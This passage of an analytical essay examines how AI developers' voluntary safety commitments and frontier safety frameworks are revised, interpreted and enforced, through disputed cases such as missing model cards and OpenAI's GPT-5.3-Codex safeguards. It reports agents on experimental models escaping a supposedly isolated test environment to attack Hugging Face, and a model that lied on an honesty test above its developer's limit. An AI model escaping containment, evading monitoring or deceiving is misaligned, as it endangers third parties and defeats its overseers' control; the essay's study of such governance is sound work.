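The British government did not take on the role either. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the magazine asked the UK technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The magazine had reason to ask, because Politico had reported that three of four developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the early access to their models that they had agreed to at the previous summit. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", though the disputes over IBM,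 Samsung and paragraph IV suggest otherwise.

The later summits left the commitments much as they were. The Paris declaration noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but contained no shared thresholds, and neither the United Kingdom nor the United States signed it. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute was still using the 2024 text and checking whether each company had published its own framework. Neither summit appears to have appointed anyone to interpret the commitments. The Midas Project, METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have made their own counts instead, but no signatory has agreed to accept any of their verdicts as final.

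### How the commitments do on the six tests

1. Public: pass. Anyone can read the text, although there are no past rulings to read alongside it.
2. One clear answer: fail. The publication deadline comes closest, and even there careful observers counted different numbers of breaches. The thresholds give no common answer at all.
3. Recognised interpreter: fail.
4. Stable: partial pass. The wording has stayed the same since May 2024, but companies can change the thresholds that give it most of its content, provided they explain themselves.
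5. Applies alike to all: partial pass. The duty to publish is the same for everyone. The duty not to release a dangerous model can forbid company A from doing what it allows company B to do.
6. Acceptable to the audiences needed: pass, as far as public statements show. Companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed, and prominent researchers welcomed the text. They included Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the model behind these tests, who praised its flexibility as well as the joint commitment to best practices.

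The Seoul commitments leave companies in control of their own thresholds, which helps explain both why they pass on acceptability and why they fail on clear answers. This control made the commitments easy to sign, but it also means that audiences gain less protection from enforcing them. Customers and employees did not sign anything, so little is known about what they would sacrifice to enforce the text.

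### Was a duty to publish the most that companies would accept?

Defenders of the commitments can argue that agreeing on thresholds was impossible in 2024 and that a duty to publish was a necessary first step. Ben Garfinkel, director of GovAI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for national regulation.

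Both predictions have partly come true. SaferAI could compare twelve companies' frameworks only because the companies had published them. Its researchers point out that when one company makes a specific commitment, others find it harder to dismiss the same commitment as impractical. Zhang and colleagues write that the frameworks have also informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. The commitments don't explain every framework, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs or were already working on them before they signed. But the rush to publish in early 2025 suggests that the deadline prompted several of the other companies.

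Nobody can prove that stricter terms would have failed. The best evidence is that governments also failed to agree on shared thresholds, which they had set out to do by the same summit. In addition, eight of the twenty companies did not keep even the promise to publish. The European code of practice, which has stricter terms, provides mixed evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing the code also helps companies show that they comply with a binding law, so the fact that they signed in 2025 is weak evidence of what they would have accepted voluntarily a year earlier.

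The defence is strong for thresholds, which depend on unsettled science and affect which products a company can sell, but weaker for the rest of the text. The signatories could have listed the minimum contents of a framework, chosen a body to settle disputes about compliance, or set a date for putting the frameworks into practice without agreeing on how much risk is tolerable.

Paragraph VI requires companies to carry out their commitments but sets no date by which they must finish. In June 2026, sixteen months after the Paris deadline, the Future of Life Institute recorded Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. An audience might think that sixteen months was too long, but without a finishing date it could not call the delay a breach.

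## Keeping the rule fixed when developers rewrite their frameworks

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since late February 2026. Frequent revision makes a framework harder to enforce, because a developer about to break a rule can sometimes change the rule first.

Suppose the merchants' agent posts his terms in the market, promises never to sell to relatives, and adds that he may revise the terms. On the morning he plans to sell the cargo to his cousin, he crosses out the promise. The sale then breaks no current term, but the merchants who shipped their goods a month earlier, relying on the old terms, still lose their money. AI developers commonly reserve a similar power. METR lists plans for updating the policy among the usual elements of a safety framework.

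### Which version counts?

Suppose a framework requires outside testers to check a model's safeguards before release if the model has crossed a threshold. A developer starts training a model in March, and it crosses the threshold in April. On 10 May the developer deletes the requirement, and on 20 May it releases the model without the check. After complaints, it restores the requirement in July. An observer judging the release in August would find a breach under both the version in force during training and the current version, but not under the version in force at release.

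Judging past conduct by the current version of a developer's framework is the worst choice. A developer could erase a breach by deleting the clause it broke, or be condemned for conduct that its framework allowed at the time. Nobody could work out the verdict before acting, so the standard would lose one of the main benefits of a public rule.

Holding a company to the version of its framework in force when it releases a model is easier to defend, because everyone can see the release date and look up the text. But this rewards last-minute amendments. Using the version in force when training began protects people who relied on the earlier promise, such as an employee who took a job because of it. But training has no clear starting date when companies build new models from old ones, and the older version could require a test that has since proved useless.

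An observer could combine the two by applying the version in force when the model crossed the threshold, plus any stricter rules the developer adopted before release. In the example, this would make the May release a breach. But outsiders rarely know exactly when a model crossed a threshold, so they would need the developer or an auditor to record the date.

xAI shows how much the choice can matter. Its February 2025 draft had specific thresholds for cyberattacks, Grok 4 exceeded them in July, and the final framework appeared in August without them. Judging Grok 4 by the final text would excuse the release with a document that xAI published afterwards. Judging it by the draft treats a proposal as a promise. The fairest description is probably that xAI released the model before it had a final rule and then adopted one that was harder to apply.

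An amendment can also be a breach in itself. Anthropic promises that its board will approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. It also promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences. Skipping any of these steps would break the policy, even if the new wording was sensible. An amendment can also violate a separate promise, such as the duty under the Seoul commitments to explain changes. But if a developer has reserved the right to revise its framework and follows its own procedure, critics have little basis in the text for calling the revision a breach. They have to argue that the original promise included an unwritten promise not to withdraw it.

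### Changes made close to the moment of use

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to guard against. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

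On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote. Its stated reason is that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from theft by an employee. That account of the risk is plausible, but it doesn't explain the timing. Under the version in force until 14 May, Anthropic would have had to protect the model against some insiders whom the new version didn't cover. Its security may already have met the old standard, in which case the amendment didn't excuse any shortfall, but an outsider can't tell from the changelog.

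Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, with version 3.0 that September. The Future of Life Institute credits the company's updated framework with covering manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and the use of models inside the company, but it also told Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pause commitments. A framework can therefore cover more dangers while requiring less when one appears, so it isn't enough to ask whether a new version is stronger or weaker overall.

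Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. According to GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves the most demanding standards into the recommendations.

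Anthropic justifies this by citing a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

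The timing of the amendment supports both sides. Anthropic changed the promise before the situation it feared had arisen, so it can say that it gave a warning instead of breaking its word under pressure. But a promise to pause is only valuable if it holds when the developer has a lot to lose by pausing, and after the amendment nobody will find out whether this one would have. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Their complaint is about the amendment itself, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic ever having failed to pause when the old policy required it.

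On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment and to reflect what future models could do. Axios noted that most of the document dated from 2023. Critics were already relying on the existing text. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on safety experts who thought OpenAI might have passed its own limits, and quoted the framework's requirement to halt development of a Critical model. If the rewrite removes that requirement, anyone judging what OpenAI did that summer will need the old version.

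OpenAI kept its existing framework in place through the release of Astra. It applied the framework to the model on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again measured the model against it on the day of release. The company also tightened some practices during the transition, extending monitoring from only the training runs it considered riskiest to all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, so an audience deciding that autumn whether to defend the halt clause could not know how much longer it would last.

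### The July 2026 study

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index provides the broadest evidence that companies have weakened their commitments. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. It drew on public documents and a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area from A to F and wrote justifications. Each expert decided how to weight the evidence. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

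Of the five companies that had a published framework, four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and xAI had not. Four of five is a better measure than four of all nine companies, because the other four had no published framework to weaken.

This figure counts companies, so it treats one that deleted a pledge the same as one that added a condition, and it does not measure how much risk either change added. The grades show that the panel considered more than whether a company had retreated. Anthropic received a B-minus for its safety framework, the best mark of the nine, although the institute told it to reverse its change. A company that never promised much has little to retreat from, and xAI received a D although it was not on the list of companies that had retreated.

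The panel complained that the companies were "moving the goalposts", which they can do openly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) kept closer to this complaint than WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which described the leading companies as having "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. "Quietly" doesn't fit Anthropic, which announced its new policy and explained the reasons at length.

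### Duties that depend on rivals

Some frameworks can change in effect without anyone editing them. A competitor-relative clause makes a developer's duties depend on what rivals' models can do or how rivals safeguard those models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and it warned that standards could weaken collectively as a result.

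OpenAI's clause, which dates from April 2025, allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The clause was part of the framework OpenAI applied to Astra in September 2026, but the planned rewrite makes its future uncertain.

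Anthropic's competitor-relative clauses have been in its policy since version 3.0 and remained in version 3.4, from July 2026. They work in the opposite direction, adding duties when rivals are far behind or behaving well. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. It will also try to copy a rival's better safeguard if doing so costs no more than it cost the rival, but won't necessarily delay anything.

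These clauses leave a gap when a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors are behaving well, so neither duty to delay applies. One careless company can therefore release Anthropic from its duty to match the careful ones. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not commit to doing so.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a rival model with the same ability could keep Meta's model below that level. Both companies have since updated their frameworks, so anyone citing these clauses against a more recent release should first check that they still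 apply.

The companies have put similar conditions on a joint pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But their support depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms, and no company promised to pause first. The proposals did not settle what would trigger a pause or who would judge compliance.

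### How three companies can weaken their safeguards without a breach

Suppose companies A, B and C block 95, 94 and 93 per cent of dangerous requests. Their frameworks contain the following rules:

- Company A must block at least one percentage point more than B.
- Company B must block at least one point more than C.
- Company C must stay within ten points of A.

C wants fewer false alarms, so it drops to 85 per cent, which its rule allows. B sees this and drops to 86, and A follows to 87. C's rule now allows it to drop to 77.

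| Percentage of dangerous requests blocked | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| After one round | 87 | 86 | 85 |
| After two rounds | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| After three rounds | 71 | 70 | 69 |

C's model originally let through 7 of every 100 dangerous requests and now lets through 31. Every company always followed its framework, and none amended it. An observer who holds each developer to its own framework would find nothing to punish.

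A and B could also defend their decisions individually. If attackers can choose among the three models, they will use C's, so stricter safeguards at A and B would mostly inconvenience honest customers. OpenAI's clause relies on this reasoning, which is sound for a single decision when the weaker rival won't respond. In this example, however, A's cut in safeguards allows C to make its next one.

OpenAI's conditions would stop this spiral if all three companies adopted them. Each company could lower its safeguards only to a level above a weaker rival's, so C, the weakest, couldn't move first, and A and B could fall only to just above C's 93 per cent. If a fourth company blocked only 60 per cent, the other three could still fall to just above 60, but they couldn't then cause each other to go lower. The spiral can happen only if at least one company's rule lets it fall below its rivals.

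A fixed minimum would also stop it. If A had promised never to go below 90 per cent, C could fall no lower than 80. Anthropic has something like this for its less advanced weapons threshold, where it plans to keep protections at least as robust as its existing ones whatever other companies do. The minimum is reliable only if the company is willing to keep it in the policy.

### Revision as learning, and revision as escape

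Anthropic's history is good evidence that developers revise their frameworks because they learn. After a year under its first policy, it reviewed its compliance and disclosed several failures. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required, because its methods couldn't measure such a margin with confidence. The second version of the policy extended the testing interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also replaced the exact margin with a more general requirement.

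A rule protects no one if nobody knows how to follow it, and a developer forced to keep such a rule forever would write a vaguer one next time. Anthropic also disclosed failures that outsiders would probably never have found. But each fix made the rule easier to satisfy, and one of the two lessons Anthropic drew from the review was that it needed "to incorporate more flexibility into our policies".

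People who think developers revise their frameworks to escape commitments can cite a prediction from July 2024. According to Model Republic, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued then that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Anthropic's February 2026 change fits that prediction, but it also fits Anthropic's own explanation. Both accounts imply that a developer facing strong rivals will drop a costly unilateral promise, though they differ on whether keeping it would have made anyone safer.

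A company's motives are hard to observe, but outsiders can see how it changes its framework. The simplest requirement is a complete record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online and provides marked-up comparisons for several of them, though not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

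A log can also be complete without being very informative. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". In its April 2025 log, OpenAI explained that it removed the terms "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its practical work. Someone who read only that entry could miss that the old release limit had used the term "medium". The log would be more informative if OpenAI listed the old duty beside the new one and stated whether the new one allows anything that the old one forbade.

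Stated reasons also help if somebody could check them. When a company says "our tests can't measure this margin," other researchers can try to show how to measure it. "Our rivals may be less careful" is a less useful reason because a company could use it to justify dropping almost any burdensome promise.

Notice periods address last-minute changes. Anthropic may publish an amendment on the day it takes effect. If it had to give 90 days' notice before loosening a rule, the insider exclusion of May 2025 would have started in August, and Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard at its release. Stricter rules could still apply immediately. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify a material change to their framework within 30 days of making it, which creates a record but gives no one time to object beforehand.

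Outside approval would be the strongest check on changes to a framework, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires it. Anthropic's board decides after consulting the Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for risk reports, but it can't veto changes to the policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. In the cotton trade, both merchants and mills had to ratify an amendment, which could take years. That would be too slow for AI, but an outside body could be given a few weeks to answer, and only changes that loosen a duty would need its approval.

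Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why such a check would be useful. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out. It replaced the policy two weeks later, clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, a model that speeds up research does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress stays steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

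Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. That may well be right, since improvement at a steady pace is not runaway. But the company was redefining a limit as its models approached it, and only insiders could see how close they were. It could address much of the suspicion by testing its next model against both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

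## Deciding disputed cases

An observer who has found the right version of a company's framework may still disagree with the company about whether it broke a commitment. They may disagree about the facts, what the rule means, or which rule applies. Each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy, so it helps to identify the kind before deciding who is right.

Suppose the merchants' agent has promised in his posted terms never to sell to relatives, and a merchant accuses him of selling flax to a cousin. The agent might reply that the buyer is a stranger with the same surname, a factual dispute that a family register could settle. He might instead admit that the buyer is his wife's cousin but insist that relatives by marriage don't count. The register couldn't settle that dispute, because it is about what "relatives" means. Or he might say that the promise covered only silk, and that he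 sells flax under older terms that allow sales to anyone.

### Three steps for diagnosing a dispute

1. Ask each side to point to the sentence it is relying on. If they choose different sentences, they disagree about which rule applies.
2. If they choose the same sentence, describe the conduct in words that both accept and ask whether it breaks the rule. If their answers differ, they disagree about what the rule means.
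3. If they can't agree on a description, ask both sides to judge each description in turn, supposing that it were true. If they reach the same verdict as each other on each description, they disagree only about the facts.

Deciding a disputed case starts with the rule, because the rule determines which facts are relevant. An auditor or a good record can settle questions of fact, but questions about what the rule means need an interpreter whom both sides accept. A company can prevent most arguments about which rule applies by naming the governing document before it releases a model.

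### Google's late model card

A model card, which some companies call a system card, describes a model's abilities, safety tests and known limits. Developers usually publish one with each major model. The Seoul commitments required Google to report publicly on its compliance and, under paragraph VIII, to explain any role outsiders played in assessing risks. In 2023, it and other companies had also promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models.

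Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics thought the omission broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers made a similar accusation in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) published the letter, which cited paragraph VIII and called the release a "troubling breach of trust". According to TIME, the signatories came from several parties, included the former defence secretary Des Browne, and asked Google to clarify its commitment.

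Google had called the March version experimental, and it published a model card in mid-April. It later said it was keeping its Seoul commitments. Campaigners and lawmakers disagreed with the company, and no official ruling appears to have followed. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) described the safety report as delayed, which is more accurate for August than calling it missing.

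Nobody disputes the dates, and both sides appeal to the Seoul text, so they disagree mainly about meaning. The Seoul commitments don't say whether an experimental release counts as a release, or how soon after it a company must report. Paragraph VIII doesn't mention model cards or set a deadline, so it is a weak basis for complaining that a model card was late. It better supports another of the lawmakers' complaints. Ben Lake, one of the signatories, wanted Google to be open about who tests its systems, which is close to what the paragraph covers.

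The promise to the White House deals more directly with reports on new models, but it sets no deadline either. If Google had promised to publish a card by the day the public could first use a model, whatever the company called the release, the March launch would clearly have been a breach.

### Grok 4 and the custom of publishing a card

xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, but its own framework was still a draft when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the model came without a system card.

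Researchers at rival companies objected within days. According to Futurism, Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that publishing such cards was customary, and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as companies that did so. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". KnowTechie reported that xAI said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, although it had released no results. Barak and Marks agreed, but both worked for xAI's competitors, so neither was a neutral judge.

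xAI published a card for Grok 4 that August, about six weeks after the release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses a test from it that measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, so xAI has since followed the custom at least once more. Criticism may have prompted the change, but xAI also finished its framework that August and may have planned to publish both.

The main disagreement was about which rule applied. The critics relied on an industry custom, while xAI had signed a general promise of public reporting with no deadline. The custom was clearer than the ones Bernstein's hay dealers failed to write down, since Barak could name four companies that followed it. But it was less clear about when to publish than about whether to publish. Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card less than four months earlier, and KnowTechie noted that OpenAI and Google had sometimes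 been slow too. A critic could therefore fairly say that xAI had departed from normal practice, but would have found it harder to prove that xAI had broken a promise by the day of release.

xAI's reply also raised a question of fact that outsiders couldn't answer. Without the results, nobody outside the company could tell how thoroughly it had tested Grok 4. That would matter under a rule that required testing, but not under a rule that required publication.

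### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out its cybersecurity rules in a table with columns for threshold definitions, risks and safeguards. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the model's developers did not intend) for "large-scale internal deployment". The risk column describes a model that could escape OpenAI's monitoring and containment "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

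On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's staff also used the model. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI monitored all internal use of Codex through the standard tools, but only after the fact. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment.

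The Midas Project accused OpenAI of deploying GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

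Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. Model Republic, where the Midas Project published its own review of the case, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public ruling by early December.

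Fortune corrected Nolan's article the day it ran, but the correction did not settle the dispute. The magazine moved OpenAI's denial higher, changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim, and clarified why OpenAI had added its explanation to the system card.

Both sides rely on the same row of the same table and disagree about what it means. OpenAI's reading has more support than its critics acknowledge. The last column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column before it. The only risk there that concerns a misaligned model also involves long-range autonomy. The High row for biology describes no such risk and requires no misalignment safeguards.

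The critics' reading fits the words better. The definition of the High threshold doesn't mention autonomy, and the safeguard column has no exception for models that lack it. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. If the cybersecurity row applied only to models with that autonomy, it would largely repeat this requirement. OpenAI also conceded that a reader could take the row to cover every High model it deployed internally.

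OpenAI explained what it meant in the document that accompanied the release, so nobody outside the company could have relied on the explanation beforehand. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. That argument holds under either reading of the rule, because a company that interprets its own rule when it needs an exception will look as if it is excusing itself.

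OpenAI's reading leaves open the factual question of whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, but the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and running multi-stage attacks. An auditor could not settle the question from the records alone, because nobody had yet agreed on how much autonomy was enough.

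Companies also have a reason to resolve such doubts in their own favour. Model Republic quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but outsiders who can't see the evidence can't easily tell whether a decision was reasonable or just convenient.

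### The missing risk tiers for Astra

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California's law, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model would receive a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require certain safeguards.

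OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law at least three times.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. It had published test results for the models under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

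The public argument has mostly been between those two parties. Two weeks later, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, but in an investigation of a different matter, the attack on Hugging Face. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. The office does not appear to have ruled on the missing tiers.

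The parties rely on different documents, so they mainly disagree about which rule applies. OpenAI's reply would be a good answer if the Frontier Governance Framework merely described the Preparedness Framework for regulators. The reply is harder to accept if the newer document contains duties of its own, and a promise to give every model four tiers looks like such a duty.

A promise to assign a tier is not necessarily a promise to publish it. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it kept the narrower promise, and someone with access to its records could confirm that quickly. OpenAI could resolve most of the complaint by publishing twelve numbers, four for each of the three releases. To prove that it had assigned the tiers on time, it would also need to show when it did so.

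### Which model was Google running?

Few public accusations are mainly about facts, perhaps because accusers prefer cases where the facts are already known. One exception concerns Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model spends longer on hard problems. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released a version of Deep Think that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent.

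Model Republic asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the company said it had also run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

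The inference is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Google's records would show which model was running and when the company tested it. They could also clear Google even if the Midas Project is right about the model, because the promise was to evaluate an improved model, and Google says it did. An auditor could settle this dispute without deciding any hard question about what the framework means.

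### A failure that nobody denied

Observers agreed much faster about OpenAI's July 2026 failure to contain its models. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure, isolated environments. During one test, agents running on its experimental models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

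In a letter from several states on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its isolated environment was isolated, and added, "It was not." OpenAI had already said publicly in July that its technology had hacked another company on its own. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that when California sued in November, the company's spokesperson complained that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. That reply did not deny the escape. Agreement on this point crossed party lines, since Iowa's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat.

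The case was easy to decide for three reasons. A test environment is not isolated if a model inside it can attack a company outside, so nobody had to estimate a probability or interpret a word such as "sufficient". Hugging Face had experienced the attack and could describe it without relying on OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned what had happened from Hugging Face. OpenAI then confirmed the main facts, so there was no need for a long investigation into whether the escape had occurred.

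The agreement covered only the failure of containment. California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public and broke its own internal policies, and no court has decided those claims yet. The state sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, so a judgment might not settle what OpenAI's safety framework means.

People also disagreed about how dangerous the models were. In July, Calvin told Fortune that it looked "awfully like" one of them had met OpenAI's definition of Critical, and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading supported this. OpenAI's later decision to class Astra as Critical did not settle the disagreement, because Astra was a different model. People quickly agreed on whether the models had escaped, but not on which threshold the models had reached.

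### Are dates easier to agree on than risks?

In the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Astra, nobody seriously denied that a document or rating was missing from the public record at release. In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face models, people disagreed about whether a model had a dangerous ability. This fits the idea that people agree more often about dates and publication than about whether a risk is acceptable.

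It is easier to agree that a document is missing than that its absence is a breach. Google and OpenAI both denied breaking their commitments, and each could point to a gap in the text or to another document. Observers also disagreed on how many companies had missed the Seoul deadline, even though its date was fixed. A date helps people reach a common verdict only if the rule also specifies what the company must publish and for which models.

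The cases are also a poor sample. Accusers chose them, and the Midas Project made several of the accusations. An outsider can notice a missing model card on the day of release but may never learn that a company accepted too much risk, so publication cases are probably overrepresented. Model cards that arrive on time and risk assessments that everyone accepts don't make the news, so the cases can't show how often people agree about either kind of rule.

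The Hugging Face escape suggests that agreement depends more on whether outsiders can observe a yes-or-no answer than on whether a pledge concerns publication or risk. The escape involved a serious danger, yet people agreed quickly because someone outside the company could observe whether it had happened. Outsiders can often check a promise to publish a card in the same way, but usually not a promise to keep risk acceptable. A company can make parts of a risk promise observable, for example by committing that a model under test will have no route to the internet.

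### Would companies dispute any rule?

A sceptic could reply that clearer rules won't help, because a company with a product to sell will always find a defence. The dispute over xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gives this view some support, because it arose despite a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Model Republic accuses xAI of ignoring its rule. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

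The numerical limit still left xAI with fewer defences. xAI could not deny that 71.9 exceeded the limit of 50, so it had to argue that the rule did not cover the model. It could have ruled out that defence in advance by adding a sentence that listed any exempt models. OpenAI had more room to defend itself in the Codex dispute because a clause was unclear and OpenAI had no robust way to measure the ability in question. Model Republic also reports that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent. The limit may have influenced the company, or the company may have learned to score just under it.

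Reputational enforcement can work without a confession. The merchants could all leave the agent while he still protested his innocence, as long as they agreed with each other. A better test of a rule is therefore how long people with no stake in the outcome remain divided. The table compares the five main cases as of early December 2026.

| Case | Main disagreement | How long it lasted | Who agreed |
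|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card | Meaning | The card came after about three weeks. Lawmakers still called its absence at launch a breach five months after the release. | Everyone on the dates, but not on the breach |
| Grok 4's model card | Which rule | The card came after about six weeks. | Researchers at two rival companies |
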